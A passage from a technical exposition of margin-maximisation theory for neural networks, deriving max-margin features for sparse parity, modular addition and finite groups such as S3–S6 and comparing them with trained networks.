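The theorem assumes that the power in the activation function equals k, the number of relevant bits. This builds the value of k into the network, though not which bits are relevant, and the prediction depends heavily on this match.

If the power is smaller than k, no term can contain all the relevant bits. Every neuron then has an average margin of zero, so no network of this kind can classify all the inputs correctly. The same is true if the power exceeds k by an odd number.

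If the power is k+2, the network can solve the task, but the largest margin no longer belongs to a network that ignores the irrelevant bits. Take a parity of two bits and the activation x⁴. The average margin of a neuron is now

u₁u₂ (w·b) · [4(u₁² + u₂²) + 12r]

where r is the sum of the squared weights on the irrelevant bits. A term now has two spare factors, and they can be an irrelevant bit multiplied by itself, which is always 1. There are three times as many orderings for this as for repeating a given relevant bit. As a result, the best neuron has a quarter of its squared input weight on irrelevant bits.

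Four such neurons with balanced signs put every input on the margin, so the certificate works here too. The largest L2,5 margin is 0.911, whereas the best network without weight on irrelevant bits reaches 0.810. Maximising the margin therefore does not always lead to the features that a person would consider relevant, though for parity it does when the activation suits the task.

### Earlier derivations of features from margins

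*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) had already derived features from margins, for networks without an activation function in which a convolutional layer feeds a single output. Such a network computes a linear function of its input, and the Fourier transform of that function is the product, frequency by frequency, of the transforms of the two layers' weights. A strength of s at some frequency requires squared weights totalling at least 2s, by the same inequality of means as in the parity proof. Keeping the weights small therefore means keeping the sum of the strengths small, which favours functions with few frequencies.

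Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this network converges to the largest margin relative to that sum, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the weights, gradients and phases all settle into fixed directions. With more than one convolutional layer, they proved only that the limit meets the first-order conditions. A fully connected linear network has no preference for few frequencies, and gradient descent leads to the ordinary L2 max-margin classifier at any depth. The waves in the convolutional network therefore come from the convolution. The network that Morwani and colleagues analyse has no convolutional layer, so any preference for waves on modular addition has to come from the data.

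Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) study a case closer to parity in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*. A read-once DNF is an OR of several ANDs in which no variable appears twice, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". In their experiments, gradient methods led to networks whose neurons lined up with the individual ANDs, although many other networks also fit the data. They proved that the globally optimal KKT points are exactly the networks with this alignment. They also proved that networks which memorise the training points are not KKT points, so gradient flow cannot converge to them. By contrast, Morwani and colleagues' certificate identifies the global optima but does not rule out other KKT points.

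The proofs also differ. Bronstein and colleagues take a network without the alignment and alter it slightly to get a larger margin, whereas a certificate compares one network with all others at once and also gives the exact value of the margin.

### Does gradient descent find the relevant bits?

The certificate does not involve training. Other researchers have followed gradient descent on parity from its random starting weights, mostly in ReLU networks.

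Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the first gradient can already reveal which bits are relevant. If all input weights of a single ReLU neuron are 1 and the loss rewards agreement with the label, the gradient for bit i depends on the average of y·x_i over the inputs in which at least half of the bits are +1. The product y·x_i contains k−1 bits if bit i is relevant, because x_i cancels a factor of y, and k+1 bits otherwise. For even k, the majority of the bits is more strongly correlated with the shorter product, so the relevant bits have larger gradients. The gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples.

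They used this to prove that gradient descent on a ReLU network learns any sparse parity with even k. The proof needs special starting weights of ±1 and batches of about n^k examples, large enough to reveal the relevant bits in one step.

Their experiments succeeded under much broader conditions. They tried up to 30 bits with k up to 4, batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples, three loss functions and 15 network designs, some with the activation x^k. Every combination solved the task in at least 20% of 25 runs for at least one of four learning rates, except that a few designs needed batches of 16 or more. In most designs, the error hardly changed for a long time and then fell suddenly, even though the weights had been moving towards the relevant bits throughout. In networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and the activation x^k, the error fell steadily from the start.

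For k=2, the task known as XOR, Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary minibatch gradient descent, training both layers of a ReLU network together, learns the parity of two bits out of n from about n examples times a power of log n. At first, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron's input weights grow exponentially along either x₁+x₂ or x₁−x₂, whichever helps with the neuron's label, and shrink along the other.

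Once the helpful parts dominate in enough neurons, the input and output weights of those neurons reinforce each other. The inputs with the smallest margins then have the strongest effect on the gradient, so training evens out the margins of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂. This brings the network close to the max-margin features because, as Glasgow notes, the neurons of a max-margin ReLU network would have only the helpful part. But the theorem covers a limited number of steps and guarantees a small loss, not a margin close to the maximum.

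Similar features can appear without a margin to maximise. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, replaced the bits with normally distributed numbers. The label then depends on the signs of x₁ and x₂, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes, so no network can have a positive margin over all inputs. They proved that the neurons still gather into four groups, along the directions x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and their negatives. The loss falls very slowly, in proportion to 1/√(log log n), because of the inputs near the boundary.

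Conversely, training can miss the features even when a positive margin is available. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a third bit that agrees with the label on most examples. The margin does not depend on how often an input occurs, so as long as every input can occur, the max-margin network over all inputs is the same as it would be without the shortcut.

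Gradient descent, by contrast, learns the third bit first if the exceptions are rare enough (a share that shrinks faster than 1/log n), and the growth of that feature suppresses the XOR features. After roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR alone, the network classifies almost all the typical inputs correctly and almost all the exceptions wrongly. Its margin is negative, so the theorems about the later path of training do not yet apply. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that if the share of exceptions stays constant as n grows, the network eventually learns XOR as well, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the shortcut.

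Training fails for parities of many bits. Earlier lower bounds showed only that every gradient method fails on some parity, which left open whether a particular parity, such as the product of all n bits, might be easy to learn. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that for any fixed parity above a minimal size, a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns nothing meaningful from gradient descent with small perturbations. A wide enough network still has a max-margin solution for such a parity, but this kind of training does not come close to finding it.

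## What does margin maximisation predict for modular addition?

The certificate method also works for modular addition, although there are now p classes instead of two. Morwani and colleagues used it to prove a theorem about the quadratic network on the full addition table, for any prime p greater than 2. If the network has at least 4(p−1) neurons, its largest L2,3 margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

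which is about 0.017 for p=7 and 4.6×10⁻⁴ for p=71. In any network that reaches this margin, every neuron with non-zero weights is a single-frequency neuron. Its three waves have the same strength, and their phases satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

### Averaging the wrong scores

The proof for parity relied on the margin being a sum over neurons. This fails with more than two classes, because different neurons can give their highest wrong score to different classes. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, one neuron gives the scores 2, 1 and 0, and another gives 2, 0 and 1. Each neuron alone has a margin of 1, but their combined scores are 4, 1 and 1, which give a margin of 3 rather than 2.

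The *class-weighted margin* avoids this problem. It is the correct score minus a weighted average of the wrong scores, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, each neuron in the example has a class-weighted margin of 1.5, and the pair has 3.

An average of the wrong scores cannot exceed the highest of them, so the class-weighted margin is never below the ordinary margin. The two are equal exactly when every wrong class with a positive weight ties for the highest wrong score. For any network with L2,3 norm at most 1, this gives the chain

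smallest margin ≤ average margin ≤ average class-weighted margin ≤ M

where M is the largest average class-weighted margin of a single neuron of length 1. The last step is the same as for parity, since the class-weighted margin splits over the neurons and the norm's exponent matches the degree.

A network whose smallest margin equals M is therefore a max-margin solution. To achieve this, it must have norm 1 and meet three conditions:

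- Every neuron with non-zero weights is a scaled copy of a best neuron.
- On each example, all the wrong classes with positive weight tie for the highest wrong score.
- Every example with positive weight has the same margin.

If one such network exists, every other max-margin network also has a smallest margin of M. Every inequality in the chain must then be an equality for each of these networks, so they must all meet the same conditions.

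Morwani and colleagues give equal weight to all p² pairs and, for each pair, to all p−1 wrong classes. This is a natural guess because the task is symmetric. Adding fixed numbers to a and b, and their sum to c, can turn any pair into any other. If p is prime, multiplying a, b and c by the same non-zero residue can turn any non-zero error c − (a + b) into any other. Both operations only reorder the entries of the weight lists, so the norm stays the same.

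### The average margin of one neuron

It helps to label each class by how far it is from the right answer. Let c = a+b−δ, so that δ=0 is the correct class and the other p−1 values of δ are the errors. A neuron's average score at the offset δ is the average of

(u_a + v_b)² w_{a+b−δ}

over all pairs (a,b). Expanding the square gives three terms, two of which do not matter. In u_a² w_{a+b−δ}, keep a fixed and let b run through all the residues. The index of w then also runs through all the residues, so the average over b is u_a² times the mean of w, whatever δ is. This term adds the same amount to the average score at every offset, so it cancels when the wrong scores are subtracted from the correct one. The same is true of v_b² w_{a+b−δ}.

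This leaves the mixed term, 2u_a v_b w_{a+b−δ}. The discrete Fourier transform writes w as a sum of complex waves, and each wave splits into a product:

exp(2πi·j(a+b)/p) = exp(2πi·ja/p) · exp(2πi·jb/p)

Averaging over a removes every part of u except the one whose frequency matches this wave, and averaging over b does the same to v. Only combinations in which u, v and w have the same frequency survive. Once the wrong scores are subtracted, the neuron's average class-weighted margin is

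2/((p−1)p²) · Σ_{j≠0} û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

Waves appear at this step of the proof because the task is addition, not because of anything in the network. A wave in the sum of two inputs can be written using products of waves in each input.

The formula is easier to read in terms of real waves. Let U_k, V_k and W_k be the strengths of the three lists at frequency k, and let φ_u, φ_v and φ_w be their phases at that frequency. Then the average is

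p/(2(p−1)) · Σ_k U_k V_k W_k cos(φ_u + φ_v − φ_w)

where k runs from 1 to (p−1)/2. A neuron of length at most 1 must satisfy

Σ_k (U_k² + V_k² + W_k²) ≤ 2/p

and any constant part of the three lists uses up some of this budget without appearing in the average.

### Why one frequency is best

The phases do not affect the neuron's length, so they can be chosen freely. The cosine is largest when φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, and a 60° error in this relation halves a frequency's contribution.

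The three strengths at a given frequency should be equal, by the inequality of means used for parity. If z_k = U_k² + V_k² + W_k² is the part of the budget allocated to frequency k, the product of the strengths is at most (z_k/3)^(3/2).

The average is highest when a neuron's whole budget goes to a single frequency, because a frequency's contribution grows with the power 3/2 of its share of the budget. Doubling the share multiplies the contribution by 2.83. A neuron that divides its budget equally between two frequencies reaches only 71% of the highest average, and one with a 90–10 split reaches 89%.

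With the whole budget on one frequency, each of the three strengths is √(2/(3p)). Substituting this into the average gives

M = √(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

which is the γ* of the theorem. As with parity, this is only an upper limit until some network reaches it.

Here the preference for few frequencies applies to each neuron separately, and the network as a whole has to use every frequency. In the convolutional networks of Gunasekar and colleagues, the same preference applied to the function computed by the whole network.

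### Combining the neurons

Morwani and colleagues cancel each neuron's unwanted waves by using eight neurons per frequency. If cos a is short for cos(2πka/p), and similarly for the sines and the other letters, the wanted wave expands to

cos(a+b−c) = cos a cos b cos c − sin a sin b cos c + sin a cos b sin c + cos a sin b sin c

Each of these four products needs a pair of neurons whose squares cancel, as in the network for two-bit parity. The difference between a sine and a cosine, or between a wave and its negative, is only a matter of phase:

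| Product | φ_u, φ_v, φ_w of the first neuron | φ_u, φ_v, φ_w of the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| cos a cos b cos c | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0°, 180°, 180° |
| −sin a sin b cos c | 90°, −90°, 0° | 90°, 90°, 180° |
| sin a cos b sin c | −90°, 0°, −90° | −90°, 180°, 90° |
| cos a sin b sin c | 0°, −90°, −90° | 0°, 90°, 90° |

In every neuron, the first two phases add up to the third, so all eight are best neurons. If their waves have amplitude 1, together they compute exactly 4cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

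With eight neurons of equal size for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies, the network has 4(p−1) neurons, or 280 for p=71. The cosines add up to (p−1)/2 at the correct class and −½ at every wrong class. (Morwani and colleagues' proof has 0 instead of −½, but the argument works as long as the wrong scores are equal.) Since the wrong classes tie and every pair has the same margin, the network meets all the conditions once it is rescaled to norm 1. This proves that M is the largest possible margin.

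The width 4(p−1) is sufficient but not necessary. Six neurons of equal size per frequency also cancel all the unwanted waves if φ_u takes the values 0°, 60°, …, 300°, with φ_v = 4φ_u and φ_w = 5φ_u, so 3(p−1) neurons are enough.

### Why every frequency must appear

The tie between the wrong classes is what forces a max-margin network to use every frequency. For p=7, the normalized margins of networks built from these groups of eight neurons, with equal shares for the frequencies they include, are:

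| Frequencies included | Normalized margin | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0055 | 32% |
| Two | 0.0117 | 69% |
| All three | 0.0171 | 100% |

For the proof, Morwani and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to the scores as a function of a, b and c together. In a max-margin network, the score of class c on the pair (a,b) must have the form

F(a,b) + γ* if c is correct, and F(a,b) otherwise

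where F can be any function of the pair. The transform of this function is the same positive number at every point (j, j, −j) with j≠0. A neuron of frequency k contributes to such a point only if j is k or −k. If a frequency were missing from the network, the transform would be zero there, which is a contradiction.

The same calculation gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem states. Each best neuron contributes a positive amount proportional to the cube of its norm, and the total must be the same for every frequency. The neurons of each frequency must therefore have an equal share of the total cubed norm, which is 1/35 for p=71. The theorem does not determine how many neurons make up that share, or their individual phases, as long as the unwanted waves cancel.

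### A network that memorises the table

Morwani and colleagues show that correct answers do not require waves by describing a quadratic network that stores the addition table pair by pair, with two neurons for each pair (a,b). In the first neuron, u has a 1 in position a, v has a 1 in position b, and w has ¼ at the correct class. The second is the same except that the entries of v and w are negative.

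On the neurons' own input pair (a, b), the first neuron contributes (1+1)²/4 = 1 to the correct score and the second contributes nothing. On a pair that shares only a or only b, the two neurons contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. The complete network gives the correct class a score of 1 and every wrong class 0.

Its normalized margin follows from a short calculation. With the weights above, the L2,3 margin is 0.169/p². This comparison is slightly unfair, because shrinking the input weights and enlarging the output weights can reduce the norm without changing any score. The norm is smallest when the three non-zero entries of each neuron have the same size s. The scores stay the same if 4s³ = 1. Each neuron then has length s√3, and there are 2p² of them, so the normalized margin is

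4s³ / (2p² · (s√3)³) = 2/(3√3 · p²)

For p=71 this is 7.6×10⁻⁵, about a sixth of γ*. In general, γ* is larger by a factor of p^(3/2)/(√2·(p−1)), which is close to √(p/2). The factor is 2.2 for p=7, 6.0 for p=71 and 7.6 for p=113.

The formula for a single neuron explains the difference. A list with one non-zero entry has the same strength at every frequency, so each neuron in the memorising network splits its budget equally among them. For p=71 there are 35 frequencies, and this split reduces the average by a factor of √35, or about 5.9. The constant parts of the lists, which do not help, account for the rest of the difference.

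Waves get their margin advantage over memorising from many neurons that each use one frequency and together cover all the frequencies. For p=71, a network with only one frequency can classify the whole table correctly, but its normalized margin is about 260 times smaller than γ*, and so about 43 times smaller than that of the memorising network.

The memorising network also meets two of the three conditions for an optimum, since all its wrong scores tie and every pair has the same margin. It computes the same function as the max-margin networks, apart from scale and a constant added to all the scores of a pair. On the full table, maximising the margin therefore determines the weights that compute the scores, but a network that uses waves cannot be identified from its scores alone.

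Morwani and colleagues conclude that training does not reach memorising solutions of this kind because their margin is lower. That conclusion depends on training coming close to the global maximum margin. Also, for p=71 the memorising network needs 10,082 neurons, but the network they trained had only 500, so it could not have stored the table in this way.

### Gromov's random phases

Gromov had arrived at weights of this form without considering margins. In each neuron of Gromov's construction, φ_u and φ_v are random and φ_w is their sum. Morwani and colleagues describe their own construction as a special case of this scheme, with carefully chosen phases instead of random ones.

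With random phases, every neuron is still a best neuron, but the unwanted waves cancel only approximately. If all waves have strength 1 and the scores are averaged over N neurons, the correct score exceeds the wrong ones by about ½, and the unwanted waves add a random error of about 1/√N to each score. With 500 neurons, the typical error is about 0.045, small compared with ½, but the dataset margin depends on the worst error among all pairs and classes. If all frequencies have equal shares, the margin approaches γ* only as the network gets wider.

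Gromov compared these weights with networks trained by gradient descent and AdamW. The trained neurons were close to periodic, and the distribution of φ_u + φ_v − φ_w peaked sharply at zero, with a narrower peak for AdamW. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the random construction, since training can adjust the phases to improve the cancellation.

Gromov's main experiments used plain gradient descent on the squared error, with no weight decay. The margin theorems described earlier do not cover this loss, which penalises scores for being too high as well as too low. The phase relation required of a max-margin network can therefore appear in training that has no known tendency to maximise the margin.

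Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the same relation under other conditions that the theorem does not cover. They trained ReLU networks on half of the addition table modulo 113 and replaced some training labels with random wrong ones. The phases of each neuron's strongest frequency approximately satisfied φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. Removing all other frequencies gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. Replacing ReLU with the square after training preserved or even improved accuracy on unseen pairs.

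A network that fits these labels cannot be a max-margin solution for the correct table, because it gets many pairs wrong. But part of the network closely resembles one, and other frequencies store the wrong labels.

### Adding more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to the sum of k residues, (a₁ + … + a_k) mod p. Each neuron now has k input lists and computes

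(u₁(a₁) + … + u_k(a_k))^k w

so the activation is the k-th power, the degree is k+1 and the norm is L2,k+1.

The proof combines the arguments for parity and for addition. Expanding the power gives terms with k factors. If a term leaves out one of the inputs, averaging over that input replaces w by its mean, and the term cancels between the correct and wrong classes. The only terms left contain every input exactly once, and there are k! of these, one for each order of the factors. As before, only matching frequencies survive the averaging, and concentrating all the weight on one frequency is best. The largest margin is

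γ* = (2p/(p−1)) · k! · (2(k+1)p)^(−(k+1)/2)

which reduces to Morwani and colleagues' formula for k=2. In a max-margin network, all k+1 lists of a neuron are waves of the same frequency and strength, the phases of the input waves add up to the phase of the output wave, and every frequency appears.

Li and colleagues' construction uses 2^(2k−2)·(p−1) neurons. The cosine of a₁ + … + a_k − c expands into 2^k products of sines and cosines, and each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons with different signs. Every additional input therefore multiplies the required width by four. For the four cases below, the first of which is Morwani and colleagues' theorem, the formulas give:

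| Inputs | Modulus | Examples in the full table | Width of the construction | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 5,041 | 280 | 4.6×10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 97 | 912,673 | 1,536 | 2.0×10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 47 | 4,879,681 | 2,944 | 1.0×10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 23 | 6,436,343 | 5,632 | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |

The margins in different rows are not directly comparable, because the norm changes with the number of inputs.

Li and colleagues note that an exponential width fits known results on the difficulty of learning parity, which is the case p=2. However, their theorem shows only that this many neurons are enough. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and the six-neuron construction shows that it is not tight for k=2.

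Li and colleagues trained networks for the last three cases, each with exactly the width of the construction. Each trained neuron had nearly all its strength at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies, which agrees well with the predicted features. But they trained the networks on only half of each table, whereas the theorem applies to the full table, and they did not report how close the margins came to γ*.

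In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) extended Gromov's random phases to many inputs, with the same activation and phase relation. The width needed for accurate answers again grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because the number of unwanted terms does. When they trained a network to add four numbers modulo 11, using half of the addition table and squared error, it also developed periodic weights.

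#### Transformers

Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads to add three, four or five numbers. Attention heads control how much each position in the input draws on the others, and this depends on the product of two weight matrices, the key and query matrices. In the trained models, these products looked like two-dimensional cosine waves, with most of their strength at a few frequencies.

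The resemblance between waves in attention matrices and waves in the input weights of squaring neurons is suggestive, but the theorem does not predict it. Attention uses a softmax, which converts scores into proportions, so the output does not scale with the weights as the proof requires. The two kinds of wave also play different roles.

Li and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sums of two to five numbers and found that the delay before generalisation shortened as the number of inputs increased. They suggest that the growing width requirement makes the task harder to memorise, but say that their theorem cannot fully explain the result. They also reduced the modulus from 97 to 31, 11 and 5 to keep the tables similar in size, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more inputs from that of a smaller modulus.

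### What the proof assumes

The theorem for two inputs assumes a quadratic activation, no biases, a prime modulus, the L2,3 norm and a dataset containing the full addition table.

The average has a simple form because the quadratic activation produces only one kind of term that contains both inputs, u_a v_b. As with parity, the power in the activation matches the number of inputs the network has to combine. The proof does not carry over directly to other powers or to ReLU.

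Biases inside the square would not change the result if the norm counted them as part of a neuron's length. A bias adds terms that contain at most one of the two inputs, and these cancel from the average just as the squares do. An optimal neuron would therefore have zero bias. This argument does not cover biases added directly to the output scores, because the network would no longer be homogeneous.

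The averages depend on having the full table. The term u_a² w_{a+b−δ} cancels because b runs through every residue for each a. If some pairs are missing, this term generally does not cancel, and neither do the combinations of mismatched frequencies. The uniform weighting then no longer proves that single-frequency neurons are best.

The derivation works for any odd modulus p greater than 1, although Morwani and colleagues state the theorem for prime p. When p is composite, some frequencies are not enough on their own to identify the answer, but the sum over all frequencies still gives every wrong class the same score.

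When the modulus p is even, the frequency p/2 has no partner. Its wave alternates between 1 and −1, and the four waves in the neuron's mixed term coincide. Under the uniform weighting, the best neuron of this frequency has an average √2 times larger than the best neuron of any other frequency. This causes no problem for p=2, where the margin is 0.272, the same as for the two-neuron network described at the start. For larger even moduli, a network made only of these neurons could only distinguish even answers from odd ones, so no network can reach the upper limit M. Finding the largest margin would then require weighting the examples or the wrong classes differently.

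The proof for odd moduli also does not cover multiplication of non-zero residues modulo an odd prime p. Doshi and colleagues use the fact that every such residue is a power of a single number g. Since g^r · g^s = g^(r+s), multiplying residues is the same as adding their exponents modulo p−1. A theorem about addition modulo p−1 would carry over to multiplication, because relabelling the inputs and outputs only reorders the weight lists, but p−1 is even. Doshi and colleagues nevertheless found that a network trained to multiply modulo 97 had periodic weights once they reordered the residues by exponent.

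The L2,3 norm is needed for the same reason that parity needs its matching norm. The certificate does not cover the L2 norm, which ordinary weight decay penalises.

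## What does it predict for other finite groups?

Matrices replace waves in groups other than modular addition. Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem about the max-margin features for some of these groups, including the permutations of three, four or five objects.

### Permutations as matrices

The six permutations of three objects form the group S3. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, swapping two of them reflects the triangle, and cycling all three rotates it by 120° or 240°. A 2×2 matrix describes each of these motions, and the matrix of a composition is the product of the two matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix R(a) to every group element a so that R(ab) = R(a)R(b). Its dimension d is the number of rows in each matrix.

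S3 also has a representation by 3×3 matrices, which reorder the coordinates of a point (x, y, z). This one splits into two parts, because reordering never changes the sum x+y+z. One part is one-dimensional and stays fixed, and the other is the two-dimensional triangle. The triangle does not split any further, so it is an *irreducible representation*, or irrep. S3 has three irreps:

- The trivial irrep assigns the number 1 to every permutation.
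- The sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, and −1 to odd ones.
- The standard irrep is the triangle.

The *character* χ(a) of a representation is the trace of R(a), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Permutations that differ only in how the objects are labelled have the same character. They make up a *conjugacy class*, and S3 has three of these:

| Irrep | Identity | Three swaps | Two three-cycles |
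|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each position in an irrep's matrices gives a list with one number per group element. If real matrices can express all the irreps, the squares of their dimensions add up to |G|, the number of elements, so there are |G| lists (for S3, 1+1+4 = 6). The lists are orthogonal, so every weight list is a mixture of them, just as every list with one number per residue is a mixture of waves. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and their entries are sines and cosines. Chughtai and colleagues used this to explain the frequencies in trained networks as irreps of the cyclic group.

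The identity behind the wave solution also carries over. The character of an irrep reaches its largest value at the identity element, so

χ(abc⁻¹) = tr(R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹)

is largest when c = ab. For the standard irrep of S3, it is 2 at the right answer and 0 or −1 at the wrong ones. The sign irrep gives some wrong answers the same value as the right one, so it cannot solve the task alone.

### The theorem

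The network is the quadratic one from before, and the dataset is the full table. Real matrices must be able to express every irrep of the group. The theorem has two further conditions, in which all sums run over the non-trivial irreps:

- The network has at least 2Σd³ neurons.
- The sum Σ d^1.5 χ(C) is negative for every conjugacy class C except the identity.

The largest L2,3 margin is then

γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5)

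In any network that reaches the maximum margin, each neuron's three weight vectors lie in the span of a single non-trivial irreducible representation (irrep), and every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one neuron.

For S3, the dimensions are 1 and 2. The required width is 2(1+8) = 18, and the margin is 2/(3√18 · 6.66), or about 0.0236. The conditions also hold for S4 and S5, the permutations of four and five objects:

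| Group | Pairs in the table | Required width | γ* | γ* compared with memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 36 | 18 | 0.0236 | 2.2 times larger |
| S4 | 576 | 126 | 0.0021 | 3.1 times larger |
| S5 | 14,400 | 1,190 | 1.33×10⁻⁴ | 5.0 times larger |

The last column refers to the network that stores the group's multiplication table pair by pair. This network works for any group and has a margin of 2/(3√3 · |G|²).

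### Where the exponent 2.5 comes from

The exponent is the sum of two parts: 1.5 for the cost of computing one character and 1 for the weight that character needs.

Written out, the trace is a sum of d³ products R(a)_ij R(b)_jk R(c)_ik. Two neurons compute each product, since their unwanted squares cancel as they did for modular addition. The squared entries in a row of R(a) add up to 1, so a typical squared entry is 1/d. Each neuron's squared length is therefore proportional to |G|/d, and its cubed length to (|G|/d)^1.5. Multiplying by the 2d³ neurons gives a total cubed norm of

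½ (3|G|)^1.5 · d^1.5

for one copy of the character.

The characters then have to be combined so that all the wrong answers tie. Weighting each character by its irrep's dimension does this, because the sum Σ d·χ over all irreps is |G| at the identity and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the trivial irrep lowers every score by 1. In S3, the right answer then scores 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. A wrong answer scores −1 + 0 = −1 if it is off by a swap, and 1 − 2 = −1 if it is off by a three-cycle.

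The extra weight d increases each irrep's contribution to the total cubed norm to d^2.5. Dividing the gap |G| by this total gives the formula for γ*.

The tie also requires each irrep's share of the network's total cubed norm to be proportional to d^2.5, where d is the irrep's dimension. In S3 the shares are 15% for the sign irrep and 85% for the standard irrep. In S5, whose non-trivial irreps have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the shares are only 0.4% for the sign irrep and a third for the six-dimensional irrep.

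### Why the theorem needs a condition on characters

This construction works for every group whose irreps are all real. The condition on characters is used to prove that no other network has a larger margin.

For modular addition, the proof gave equal weight to all the wrong answers. For other finite groups, that would favour irreps of low dimension, because the best average margin of a neuron would be proportional to 1/√d, where d is the dimension of its irrep. The best neurons for S5 would then all belong to the sign irrep, and a network of such neurons can only distinguish even permutations from odd ones.

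Morwani and colleagues therefore choose weights that make the best neurons of all the irreps equally good. The weight of a wrong answer c depends on the conjugacy class C of the error abc⁻¹, and it has to be

−Σ d^1.5 χ(C) / Σ d^2.5

These weights cannot be negative, which is where the condition comes from.

In S3, the sum for swaps is −1 + 2.83·0 = −1, and the sum for three-cycles is 1 − 2.83 = −1.83. Both are negative, so the condition holds. The three answers that differ from the correct one by a swap each get weight 0.150, and the two that differ by a three-cycle each get 0.275.

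For larger symmetric groups, only even permutations can violate the condition. Multiplying an irrep by the sign gives an irrep of the same dimension whose character has the opposite sign on odd permutations. The contributions to the sum for an odd class therefore cancel, except that of the sign irrep, because the sum excludes the trivial irrep. This leaves −1 for every odd class. In S5, the condition holds only narrowly, because the sum for five-cycles is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.70 = −0.30.

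It fails for S6. The non-trivial irreps of S6 are the sign, four of dimension 5, two of dimension 9, two of dimension 10 and one of dimension 16. Two classes break the condition:

- For permutations made of a four-cycle and a swap, the character is 1 for the sign, −1 for each five-dimensional irrep, 1 for each nine-dimensional one and 0 for the rest. The sum is 1 − 44.7 + 54 = 10.3.
- For five-cycles, the character is 1 for the sign, −1 for each nine-dimensional irrep, 1 for the sixteen-dimensional one and 0 for the rest. The sum is 1 − 54 + 64 = 11.

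The symmetry group of a regular polygon with an odd number of sides satisfies the condition whatever its size, with the same two sums as S3. The group of 60 even permutations of five objects fails it because the sum for pairs of swaps is 0.79. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups. This theorem covers three of them, S5 and the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and the theorem for modular addition covers a fourth, addition modulo 113.

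### What happens when the condition fails

Morwani and colleagues describe how to extend the result to groups that fail the condition. One picks some of the irreps and an equal number of error classes, then solves two sets of linear equations, one for the weights of the wrong answers and one for the shares of the irreps. If none of these weights or shares is negative, and none of the omitted irreps or classes would do better, the resulting network has the largest margin. Each neuron still uses one irrep, but only the chosen irreps appear. Morwani and colleagues do not show that a suitable choice exists for every group.

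An argument from game theory fills this gap. Suppose the irrep R takes up the share s_R of the total cubed norm. On an error in the class C, the right answer then leads the wrong one by an amount proportional to

Σ s_R (d_R − χ_R(C)) / d_R^1.5

The margin depends on the class with the smallest lead, so the best shares make the smallest lead as large as possible. Finding them amounts to solving a two-player zero-sum game in which one player picks an irrep and the other picks an error class. Every such game has optimal mixed strategies for both players. The first player's strategy gives the shares, the second player's gives the weights of the wrong answers, and together they form a certificate. So for every group whose irreps are all real, a wide enough max-margin network consists of single-irrep neurons.

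In S6, one optimal choice uses only the four five-dimensional and the two ten-dimensional irreps, with the five-dimensional characters weighted three times as heavily. The right answer scores 80. The highest-scoring wrong answers score 8, and they differ from the right one by two disjoint swaps, one three-cycle or two disjoint three-cycles. All other wrong answers score 0 or −12.

The matching weights put 84% on errors made of two swaps and the rest on the two kinds of three-cycle error. Under these weights, the best nine-dimensional neurons reach 83% of the best average margin, the sixteen-dimensional ones reach 70%, and sign neurons contribute nothing. No max-margin network for S6 can therefore contain any of these neurons, whereas for S5 every irrep has to appear. The largest margin for S6 is 7.3×10⁻⁶, 20% more than the theorem's formula would give.

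### Groups with complex irreps

Some groups, such as the one for modular addition, have irreps that need complex numbers. The complex irreps for modular addition are the one-dimensional waves exp(2πi·ka/p). If we set d=1 for each of these in the formula for γ*, the result is too large by a factor of √2. Real weights cannot contain a complex wave without its complex conjugate, so a neuron has to spread its weight over both.

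The theorem for modular addition handles complex irreps, but only for cyclic groups. Neither it nor the theorem for other groups covers the group of 12 even permutations of four objects, which has two complex irreps of dimension 1 and a real one of dimension 3. A proof for such groups would have to pair each complex irrep with its complex conjugate and balance irreps of different dimensions, and Morwani and colleagues do not give one.

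### What trained networks do with irreps

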